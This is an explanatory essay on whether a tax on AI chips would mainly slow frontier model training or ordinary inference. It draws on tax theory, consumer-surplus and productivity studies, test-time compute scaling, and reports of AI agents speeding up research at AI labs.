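# Whether a tax on AI chips falls on frontier training or on inference

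## Training, inference and what a chip levy taxes

A chip levy is a tax that a government charges on each AI chip when it is manufactured or imported. The amount depends on the chip and not on its use, so a buyer who trains a model more capable than any before it owes the same for the same chip as a buyer who runs a model to answer customers' questions, which is called inference. Some people who favor taxing AI computation hope to slow the development of the most capable models, which they regard as dangerous. They have less reason, perhaps none, to discourage inference. So they need to know which of the two activities a chip levy would reduce, and whether a government could spare the other.

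### What an AI chip does

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with what the user types. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. An AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small units that do this arithmetic at the same time, many more calculations at once than an ordinary processor can handle. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known accelerators. Google and Amazon also design their own, called the TPU and Trainium respectively.

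Training is computation that changes a model's parameters. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the developer starts with random parameters and runs text through the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made that token more probable, and adjusts all the parameters slightly accordingly. It repeats this process many times. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at about 240 billion tokens and that of Meta's Llama 3 (2024) at 15 trillion.

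Reinforcement learning, the other main form of training, normally comes later. The model gets a task with a checkable result, such as a programming problem with tests, and generates many attempts at it, which developers call rollouts. A program or a second model scores each rollout, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The parameters stay fixed while the model generates a rollout.

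Inference means running a model with fixed parameters to get output. The model produces one token, the software adds it to the text so far, and the model runs again for the next one. Inference for customers or other outside users is called serving. Developers also run inference internally to test models, write training data or have AI agents do programming and research. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six because it also has to work back through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

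Test-time compute is extra inference on a single problem. A model can write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 500, which takes roughly a hundred times as much computation. A user can also run the problem many times and keep the best attempt, or divide it among many agents. This often improves the answers without changing the model's parameters, so an AI system's capabilities depend partly on how much inference someone is willing to buy.

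Training and inference use the same arithmetic, so the same chip can do both. To move an accelerator from training to serving, its operator loads different software and a different set of parameters. Some designs suit one job better than the other, and a large training run needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging their corrections, while serving can run on small groups of chips. But switching is practical enough for policy proposals to rely on it. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposes that regulators make AI companies devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to inference for outside customers. The companies would keep earning money from their chips but have fewer left for building new models.

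### Excise taxes and corrective taxes

A chip levy is an excise tax, a tax on one specific good or activity. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* lists cigarettes, alcohol, gasoline and betting among the usual examples. The government can set an excise as a fixed sum per unit or as a percentage of the price.

A corrective tax, unlike an excise that exists only to raise money, is meant to reduce a harm that falls on other people. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920 and used factory smoke as an illustration. Suppose each ton of coal a factory burns does $30 of damage to the people downwind. The owner does not pay for that damage, so the factory burns some tons that are worth less to it than the price of the coal plus the damage. A tax of $30 a ton makes the owner stop burning those tons. A $10 tax would leave some of the wasteful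 burning in place, while a $60 tax would also stop the factory from burning some tons that are worth more than the coal's price plus the damage. The rate of a corrective tax should therefore approximate the external harm from one more unit of the taxed activity, meaning harm to people who neither pay for the activity nor profit from it. Faivre and Cen apply this rule to AI.

Taxing coal by the ton works because each ton does about as much damage as the next, which isn't true of hours of chip time. A 25% levy, the same rate as the tariff the United States put on a narrow class of AI chips in January 2026, would add $10,000 to the price of a $40,000 accelerator if the seller passed on the whole tax. If the owner keeps the chip for four years and it is busy 70% of the time, it works for about 24,500 hours, so the levy adds about $0.41 to each hour of training or inference, ignoring interest.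 A company that ran 100,000 of these chips nonstop for ninety days would bear about $88 million of the levy, whether it used them to train a frontier model or to draft emails for customers.

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of frontier training does $2 of external harm and an hour of serving does none. Then $0.41 is much too low for training and too high for serving, and no other single rate is right for both. If each use shrinks in a straight line as the tax rises, the least bad single rate is an average of the two harms, weighted by how strongly each use responds:

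t = (a × H + b × h) ÷ (a + b)

Here H is the harm from an hour of training and h the harm from an hour of inference, while a and b are the hours of each that users give up for every dollar of tax. If H is $2, h is zero, and a dollar of tax would remove 1 million hours of training and 3 million of inference, the best rate is $0.50 an hour, a quarter of the harm from training. If inference hardly responded to the tax, the best rate would be close to the full $2. If inference benefits outsiders, h is negative and the best rate falls.

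Even within training, the harm per hour varies. A reader commenting on *Data Taxation*, an older proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts training with carbon emissions. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, the reader argues, but the first company to train a model at a new level of capability adds more risk than a company that later trains a similar one. A levy charges both companies the same amount for the same number of chips.

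### How compute taxes entered public debate

In 2017 Bill Gates suggested a tax on robots that replace workers. Taxes on computing power became a political subject in the United States in 2026. In March Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, said on CNBC that the country should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI, though he did not specify a tax on chips (Angelo, 2026). In May the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article on the "compute tax". The economist Anton Korinek remarked that half a year earlier people heard of it "only in very select circles" (PYMNTS, 2026). Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the newspaper that it was "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

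In August, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026) suggested ending several tax breaks for new data centers and taxing their operators' gross receipts (what they take in before costs) at a low single-digit rate. A company that trains a model in its own data center takes in nothing for that work, so the proposal includes a notional minimum. For the largest operators, perhaps those with more than $25 billion of data center assets, officials would use each site's costs to estimate what it should have earned, and tax that amount if it was higher than the actual receipts. In effect, the tax would then apply to training as well as serving, at the same rate.

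On the same day, Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to tax tokens at a rate that follows the unemployment rate. Days later, Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers above one megawatt. Leddy describes both in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. None of these is a chip levy, but IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* recommends taxing inputs such as energy, chips or compute time. It cites as a model the 15% fee that the United States takes on sales of certain AI chips to China.

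### Revenue, automation and the frontier

Supporters of a compute tax often have different goals, and many want revenue. The Senate staff's paper is about funding help for workers and communities, and it promises that the proposals "will not end data center development". Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026) defends a temporary tax on GPUs as emergency revenue after sudden job losses, and counts slower adoption of robots as a minor bonus. If the goal is revenue, it hardly matters what the chips are used for, as long as someone pays the tax.

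Johnson wanted to slow automation. Jonathan Choi of Washington University and Paul Connell of the University of Wisconsin have a more elaborate version of this idea, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026). They propose a national sales tax on the use of AI, with a rate that would rise when AI reduces jobs or wages and turn into a subsidy when workers gain. Inference is the proper target for this purpose, because AI replaces workers when models are run.

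A third aim is to slow frontier development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a tax. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the compute a company may use for research and development, a progressive tax on such compute below the cap, and, for the separate problem of mass unemployment, a tax on deploying powerful systems. A chip levy falls equally on training and serving, which is a defect only for someone with this third aim.

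The aims of raising revenue and slowing AI can also conflict. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, observe that a tax which sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises real money probably does little to slow AI down. The conflict is sharper over exemptions. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider only revenue and expressly set aside taxes meant to correct harms, including existential risk. They recommend exempting AI development from a compute tax to avoid discouraging productive investment, whereas anyone worried about frontier AI would want the tax to fall on development.

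### Chips, tokens and training runs

"Compute tax" is a loose term. Gordon and Patel mean by it a tax on the computing power that trains models. The *Journal*'s version, as PYMNTS describes it, covers both training and running them. Korinek and Lockwood mean a tax on computing resources or on owning the hardware, which they contrast with a tax on what the hardware puts out, and Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, complains that the one phrase bundles two quite different proposals. The differences decide who pays for what:

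| Tax | When it falls due | Cost of training | Cost of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip levy | Once, at manufacture or import | Rises | Rises by the same amount per hour |
| Token tax | Each time a provider sells output | Largely unchanged | Rises for outside customers |
| Training tax | When a developer spends compute on building a model | Rises | Unchanged |

A token tax is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about frontier training would want. Faivre and Cen note that it misses the upstream work that produces models such as GPT and Claude, and that it could push companies toward computing that involves no sale of tokens. A training tax targets the right activity, but officials would have to find out how much training each company does in data centers where the same machines also serve customers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a possible tax on the number of arithmetic operations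 each company uses, but that count does not by itself separate training from inference. Most of a chip levy's appeal is its simplicity. Officials need only count chips and know their prices, because the levy does not depend on how the chips are used.

### Three views and four questions

One view is that a chip levy would mainly tax useful deployment. Businesses and consumers would buy fewer AI services, while companies racing to build the best model would pay the tax and keep training. A second view is that taxing inference is worthwhile in itself because inference also contributes to the risk. Serving brings in money for the next model, and test-time compute can get more out of the current one. A third view is that the levy should tax training and relieve inference, either through an exemption, so that chips used for serving are never taxed, or through a rebate, which refunds the tax once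 the owner shows what the chip was used for.

Much of the disagreement is about facts: how companies divide their compute between training and inference, and which use shrinks more when chips cost more. People also disagree about whether the two can be distinguished, since reinforcement learning consists partly of running a model with its parameters fixed. If the law did distinguish them, it is still an open question whether a tax authority could check a rebate claim on a machine that can switch from one use to the other the same day.

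## The view that a chip levy mainly taxes useful deployment

A chip levy would raise the price of computing for drug companies, banks, weather services and people writing emails. Opponents of compute taxes think these users would bear most of the damage. They base this view on tax theory and on attempts to measure what people gain from AI.

### Taxing the machine or taxing the service

Korinek and Lockwood describe AI hardware as a stock and its output as a flow. A chip levy taxes the stock, so they treat it as a tax on capital, like a tax on machine tools. A tax on the flow works like a sales tax if it falls on something households buy, such as a chatbot subscription.

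They object to taxing the stock because it stops worthwhile investments. Suppose a $40,000 accelerator would earn its owner $44,000 over its life, after running costs and in today's money. A company would buy it. With a $10,000 levy on top it would not, and then the government collects nothing from that chip and nobody gets the work it would have done. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution" and call it self-defeating, because slower productivity growth leaves less to tax. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of Anthropic, which had no say in the article.)

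Some people who hold this view would rather tax final consumption. If the rate stays constant, a household pays the same percentage whether it spends its money now or invests it and spends the proceeds later, so the tax gives it no reason to invest less. For AI, this means taxing consumer chatbots and exempting the tokens that a manufacturer or a research laboratory buys. Without the exemption, a manufacturer would pay tax on its AI and its customers would pay tax again on a price that already included the first tax.

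This advice applies while people still do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later economy in which autonomous AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. A consumption tax would then miss much of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly.

### What the other critics were answering

Albrecht calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance. He expects the cost to spread from the chips to every product made with them, and compares this with tariffs, where he says a 10% charge on imported car parts becomes a 30% tax on the finished car. A chip levy doesn't multiply this way, because the government charges it only once. If computing makes up 5% of a drug company's costs, a 20% rise in the price of computing adds 1% to the company's total costs. Albrecht is right, though,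 that the tax would be broad, since a great many industries would pay a little more.

He also applies an older argument against taxing capital. Investors who can put their money elsewhere will do so until the taxed investment pays as well as the alternatives, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, is more concerned with adoption. US labor productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, and the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF counts on AI to close part of that gap and warns that a compute tax would discourage small firms most. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to treating AI as a vice, like cigarettes. But it assumes the government would probably measure computing in tokens, and such a tax would fall on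 deployment almost by definition. Muresianu, writing for the Tax Foundation, asks readers to imagine an excise meant to slow railroads in the late 19th century, and cites evidence that tariffs on capital goods slowed American growth in the 1890s.

All of these critics are answering people who want to protect jobs or raise money, the two groups into which Reason Foundation divides the tax's supporters. Albrecht concedes that the tax may be sensible for someone who wants less AI. Much of what the critics say therefore doesn't bear on frontier risk. For example, ITIF finds that labor's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined, but this doesn't address the case for fewer frontier training runs.

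ITIF expects an American tax to push data centers toward places like Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, and Albrecht expects training runs to move to Canada or the Gulf. American users would then pay more for AI without any slowdown at the frontier. Companies could avoid a levy that the United States collects at import by relocating in this way. If the countries that make the chips collected the levy at manufacture, the buyer would owe it wherever the chip ended up.

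### Why economists leave inputs untaxed

Albrecht relies on a theorem from 1971, as do Korinek and Lockwood. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees considered a government that needs revenue or wants to redistribute income. The ideal instrument would be a lump-sum tax, which charges each person an amount that doesn't depend on what they do. Governments can't tailor such taxes to individuals, so they tax goods and wages, which changes what people buy and how much they work. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, the best policy doesn't also distort production, so the economy still produces as much as its resources and technology allow.

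The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the best policy left the economy producing less than it could. The government could then slightly lower the price of something that households buy and never sell, such as electricity. This would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Because a small price change alters demand only a little, the economy's spare capacity would cover the extra production. The original policy therefore could not have been the best one.

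Taxes on inputs can lead companies to use less efficient methods. Suppose a drug company can test a batch of compounds with $100 of computing or $110 of laboratory work. It chooses computing until a 20% tax raises the price to $120, then switches to the laboratory. The test now takes $110 of labor and equipment instead of $100 of computing, and the government collects nothing. If the government had taxed the finished drug instead, the company would have kept the cheaper method.

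AI fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. One is that firms earn no pure profit, either because they compete it away or because the government takes it, but Nvidia earns a great deal. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing such profits at compute producers is efficient, so whatever part of a levy the chipmaker absorbs may do little damage. Another assumption is that the government can tax every consumer good at any rate, but a percentage tax on a free chatbot raises nothing. Korinek and Lockwood also allow an exception when redistribution is costly. Taxes on robots, compute or tokens could then steer companies toward technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

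The Diamond–Mirrlees theorem assumes that production does no direct harm to consumers, which is the assumption that matters for frontier risk. A factory's coal is an input, but the smoke from burning it justifies a tax. Murty's *Some principles for corrective taxation of externalities in a second-best world* (2018) studies corrective taxes, including taxes on intermediate inputs, within the Diamond–Mirrlees framework. Korinek and Lockwood list taxing negative externalities among the standard lessons of tax theory. If frontier training endangers outsiders, the theorem gives no reason to leave it untaxed.

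However, the exception justifies a tax only to the extent that a use of chips causes harm. If inference endangers nobody, the case for leaving it untaxed still applies in full. On this view, a chip levy is justified for frontier training but not for everything else people do with chips.

### Benefits to people who are not customers

Albrecht suggests that the right tax on compute could even be negative (a subsidy) if using compute benefits outsiders enough. Suppose a hospital works out how to use AI to catch infections early, and other hospitals copy the method without paying. The first hospital had no reason to count the gains to the other hospitals' patients when it decided how much AI to buy.

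Economists expect such spillovers from general-purpose technologies like steam power and electricity. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) lists three marks of these technologies: wide use, many follow-on inventions and continued improvement in the core technology. AI appears to have all three. Albrecht adds learning by doing, in which the industry learns from each chip it makes or model it trains how to make the next one more cheaply.

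He has doubts about both arguments. Nvidia may capture almost all of the benefit from learning, in which case it isn't an external benefit. He also worries that people can assert whatever externality suits them, reducing the debate to claims that "AI is wonderful or going to kill us". He puts no dollar figure on the benefits. With the invented numbers used earlier, the best single rate would fall to zero if an hour of inference gave outsiders about $0.67 of benefit.

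Albrecht's own example of a spillover is that other people learn when a company trains a model. Someone who fears frontier models would count that as a harm, because the lessons help rivals build the next one sooner. The case for a subsidy is therefore stronger for inference than for training.

### What users gain from AI

The gains to paying customers and free users are easier to measure than spillovers. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month in exchange for one sum, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers they estimated the share of users who would refuse each amount, and from those shares the average compensation users would need.

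The average valuation was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users, up from $116 billion in July 2025. This is consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, when the main providers' US revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

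A few enthusiasts account for much of the total. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for $11.48 a month, while 12% refused even $500. The economists counted no valuation above $500, which lowers the average. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, though, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on AI. Card payments suggest they are. In the survey, 25.5% of users had access to a paid subscription, but Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card data on 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% paid for one of the four main AI services in April 2026. If a little over half of adults use AI, that is roughly one user in twenty. Employers and relatives pay for some of the others, but probably too few to explain the whole gap.

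The survey leaves out what businesses gain. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review that he last updated in March 2026, covers many of the studies:

| Setting | Studied | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support at a large software company | 5,172 agents | 14–15% more problems solved per hour |
| Programming at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | Nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more completed code changes |
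| Programming in projects the developers knew well | 16 experienced developers | 19% slower |
| Breast cancer screening in Sweden | 105,934 women | 44% fewer scan readings, 29% more cancers found |
| Small businesses in Kenya | 640 owners | No significant average effect on revenue or profit |
| Office and other work in Denmark | 25,000 workers in 11 occupations | No measurable effect on earnings or hours |

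*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 16 estimates for programmers and finds an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. That would move an average programmer to about the 63rd percentile of those working without AI. Nearly all the variation between the estimates comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

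The effect on the whole economy is harder to see. Imas thought in March that AI was starting to show up in the national productivity figures. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June, judged the effect small so far and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Most of the trials tested models from 2025 or earlier, when companies had little experience with AI agents that can do long tasks alone, so the trials probably understate what businesses gain now.

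### What a levy would cost

A levy would take away only part of this value, because most people would keep using AI and give up the uses they care about least. The $183 billion is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from a moderate tax, and a simple calculation gives a better one.

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on computing for inference, and a levy raises the price of that computing by 20%. (A 25% levy would raise it that much if chips made up four-fifths of the cost of computing and sellers passed on the whole tax.) How much use falls depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. This example assumes an elasticity of 1, which is close to the preliminary short-run estimates for AI models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*.

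One unit here is the amount of computing that costs $1 before the levy. Buyers purchase 100 billion units at that price. When the levy raises the price to $1.20, they buy about 80 billion, and the government collects 20 cents on each, or $16 billion in total. The users lose that money, but the government can spend it, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole.

The social loss comes from the 20 billion units that nobody buys any more. Each was worth between $1.00 and $1.20 to its buyer, about $1.10 on average, and used up $1 of resources. The average loss is therefore 10 cents a unit:

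lost surplus = ½ × $0.20 × 20 billion = $2 billion a year

A higher tax removes more units, including more valuable ones, so the loss grows with the square of the rate. The loss would be $0.5 billion if the price rose by 10% and $8 billion if it rose by 40%.

Opponents of the levy can fairly say that $2 billion is too low. The calculation leaves out benefits to people other than the buyer and seller. If each unit of inference gave them 25 cents of benefit, losing 20 billion units would cost them $5 billion. The calculation also assumes that a $1 unit takes $1 of resources to supply. If 40 cents of the price were profit for the chipmaker and the cloud company, society would lose a further $8 billion. However, sellers with such margins might absorb part of the levy to keep their customers, and use would then fall less.

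Free users complicate the estimate too. They pay nothing, so a price rise doesn't lead them to drop their least valuable questions. The AI company decides what to cut, perhaps by lowering everyone's daily limit or switching them to a weaker model, and some of what it cuts may be worth far more than $1.20 a unit.

Slower adoption could cost the most. Businesses take time to learn what AI is good for, and a higher price gives them a reason to put that off. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 executives in which the implied productivity gain from AI in 2025 was about 0.4% in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction, and about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, a 0.4% gain is worth $120 billion a year, so a one-month delay would cost $10 billion. No one has shown that a 20% price rise would cause such a delay, but even a short one would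 cost more than the $2 billion.

### Whether the loss could be worth it

Someone worried about frontier AI can agree that the levy has all of these costs and still support it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that frontier training could lead to a disaster costing $10 trillion. Lowering the chance of it by one in 5,000 each year would be worth $2 billion a year, enough to cover the basic loss. If spillovers and slower adoption raised the loss to $20 billion, the levy would have to lower the chance by one in 500. People who think the danger is serious would consider either reduction worth the loss. The government could also use the $16 billion to cut other taxes, and the resulting economic gain would offset some of the loss.

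But the bargain depends on the levy reducing frontier training. In the earlier example, a ninety-day run on 100,000 chips incurred about $88 million in tax. A developer that expects its next model to bring in billions may pay that, and users would then have given up useful AI for almost no reduction in risk. Even if the levy did reduce training, a tax on training alone could achieve the same reduction without the loss to users, provided officials could tell which chips were used for training.

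## The view that taxing inference also reduces risk

A tax on training alone looks better than a chip levy as long as inference is harmless. If running models adds to the danger, the part of the levy that falls on users also reduces risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where inference did no harm, the best single rate was $0.50 an hour. If an hour of inference caused 50 cents of harm, the best rate would rise to about $0.88.

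Most of the evidence that inference is risky comes from people who study AI progress or regulation and don't discuss taxes. They may be right about the risk even if a tax is a poor way to reduce it.

### More capability from the same model

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, shows how much test-time compute can add to a model's ability. For any position, its model estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. The program can play the most promising move at once, or it can search first, running the model thousands of times on positions that might follow. The finished program had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search and the same parameters, far above any human player's rating.

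*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord 2025) uses this example and argues that something similar holds for language models. Ord cites research in which increasing inference on a task tenfold often helped as much as increasing pretraining by a factor of three to ten. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference is worth about five times the pretraining.

Ord writes about regulation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations falls below both thresholds, but Ord estimates that with 10,000 times the usual inference it might perform like a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that the extra inference sometimes takes as much computation as a small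 training run, so regulators can use training thresholds for a first screening but can't rely on them alone. A tax on training alone would also miss the capability that models gain from extra inference.

A recent result fits this argument. Live Science reported in September 2026 (*Why would you ruin your career?*) that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had less left to discover. They were also running a very strong model, and a weak one might have made no progress in the same time.

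Ord writes that with many techniques, the results stop improving after a certain point, however much inference the user adds. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal inference might waste most of it. Developers have been raising this limit, though. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest earlier reasoning model. The gains are largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

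So test-time compute does increase capability, but a chip levy would do little to limit it. The 10,000 agents worked for 880,000 agent-hours. If each had kept one accelerator busy throughout, the 25% levy described earlier, at about $0.41 an hour, would have come to roughly $360,000, which is unlikely to deter a company trying to solve one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The levy on the ninety-day training run in that earlier example would be $88 million.

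The levy would matter more to users with a fixed budget, but still not much. If the price of inference rises by 20%, the same money buys a sixth less of it. By Ord's rule, that is equivalent to using a model with about 12% less pretraining compute. Ord cites an estimate that pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, developers would make up the loss in about a month. Even a levy that doubled the price of inference would set users back by less than four months of such growth.

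Costly inference could also make AI safer by limiting how many copies of a model can run at once. When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord thinks the first systems with human-level ability might cost more to run than a person's wages, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread. A tax would also make copies more expensive to run, but a 20% price rise reduces the number that the same money can run by only a sixth, while Ord is discussing factors of ten and a hundred.

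This argument supports a tax on everyone's inference, because anyone with access to a strong model and enough money can buy more capability, not just frontier developers. But the danger Ord describes comes from concentrating a lot of inference on a few hard problems, and a chip levy charges the same for an hour spent on those problems as for an hour spent suggesting recipes.

### AI agents that help build the next model

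Developers also use inference to make their next model. If their AI agents speed up research, making inference more expensive might slow frontier development.

Ord uses AlphaGo Zero to show how far such a process could go in principle. DeepMind trained the program to predict the moves it would choose after a search. This improved the moves it picked without searching, which in turn improved its next searches. DeepMind repeated the cycle nearly 2,000 times in forty days. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord doesn't know whether the method would work as well for language models, because the gains might run out quickly or each round might take too long.

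Some OpenAI researchers now use $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. OpenAI's researchers often run several coding agents at once, and their usage is growing faster than that of the company's other teams. OpenAI warned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in token use. For example, a researcher with ten agents may still have to wait for chips to run an experiment.

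Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built fewer or simpler things, and long code isn't always valuable.

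Writing code faster is only part of building a better model. The most direct evidence on the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures and adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true number were close to 1.3 or 3.

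METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help, instead of 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

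Readers have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The tasks mostly have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, less than a year away.

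Google seems to have had a different experience. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that the whole process of building a model had not become noticeably faster. AI had taken over some parts of the work, but people were still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a company's own assessment, although things may have changed since the October report. Experts at a July 2025 workshop were already divided, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.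 Some saw AI's growing role in research as a step toward full automation, others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's findings make the second view harder to defend, at least in Anthropic's case.

None of these studies examined the effect of a higher price for inference. If computing became 20% more expensive, a researcher using $7,000 of tokens a day would cost OpenAI at most $1,400 more a day, and OpenAI might decide that the agents were still worth it. The tax also raises the price of the chips used for experiments by the same proportion, so it gives a developer no reason to shift its research spending between agents and experiments.

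Even if agents greatly speed up research, that is a reason to tax inference inside frontier companies, not at a hospital or a bank. Research compute, meaning all the compute a developer uses to build models, includes these agents as well as training runs. Someone persuaded by METR could therefore support taxing research compute but not customers' inference. The distinction is imperfect because one developer can buy another's coding agents for its own research, which would appear in the seller's records as ordinary customer use.

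### Serving revenue and the training budget

A tax on serving could also reduce training indirectly, by leaving developers less money to spend on it. Better models attract more customers, whose payments buy more chips, which the developer uses to train a better model. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) likewise describes revenue as money for compute that keeps the "flywheel going". OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at an annual rate of about $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. (Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its share, so the two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable.)

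An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. A developer takes in $50 billion a year, spends $20 billion on computing for its customers and spends the remaining $30 billion on research compute. A levy then raises the price of all computing by 20%. The $30 billion now buys only what $25 billion bought before, which is 17% less research compute. But serving customers also costs another $4 billion. If the developer takes this from the research budget, the remaining $26 billion buys what $21.7 billion used to, and research compute falls by 28% instead of 17%.

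The developer would probably try to pass some of the $4 billion on to its customers. If it raised prices by 8%, enough to cover the extra cost of each answer, and customers cut their use to keep their spending the same, serving them would cost about $22.2 billion and research compute would fall by 23%. In general, the more of the tax users pay, the less it takes out of the training budget. Opponents of the levy say it mainly hurts users, while this argument depends on it hurting developers. It can hurt both, but each dollar of tax is paid by only one of them.

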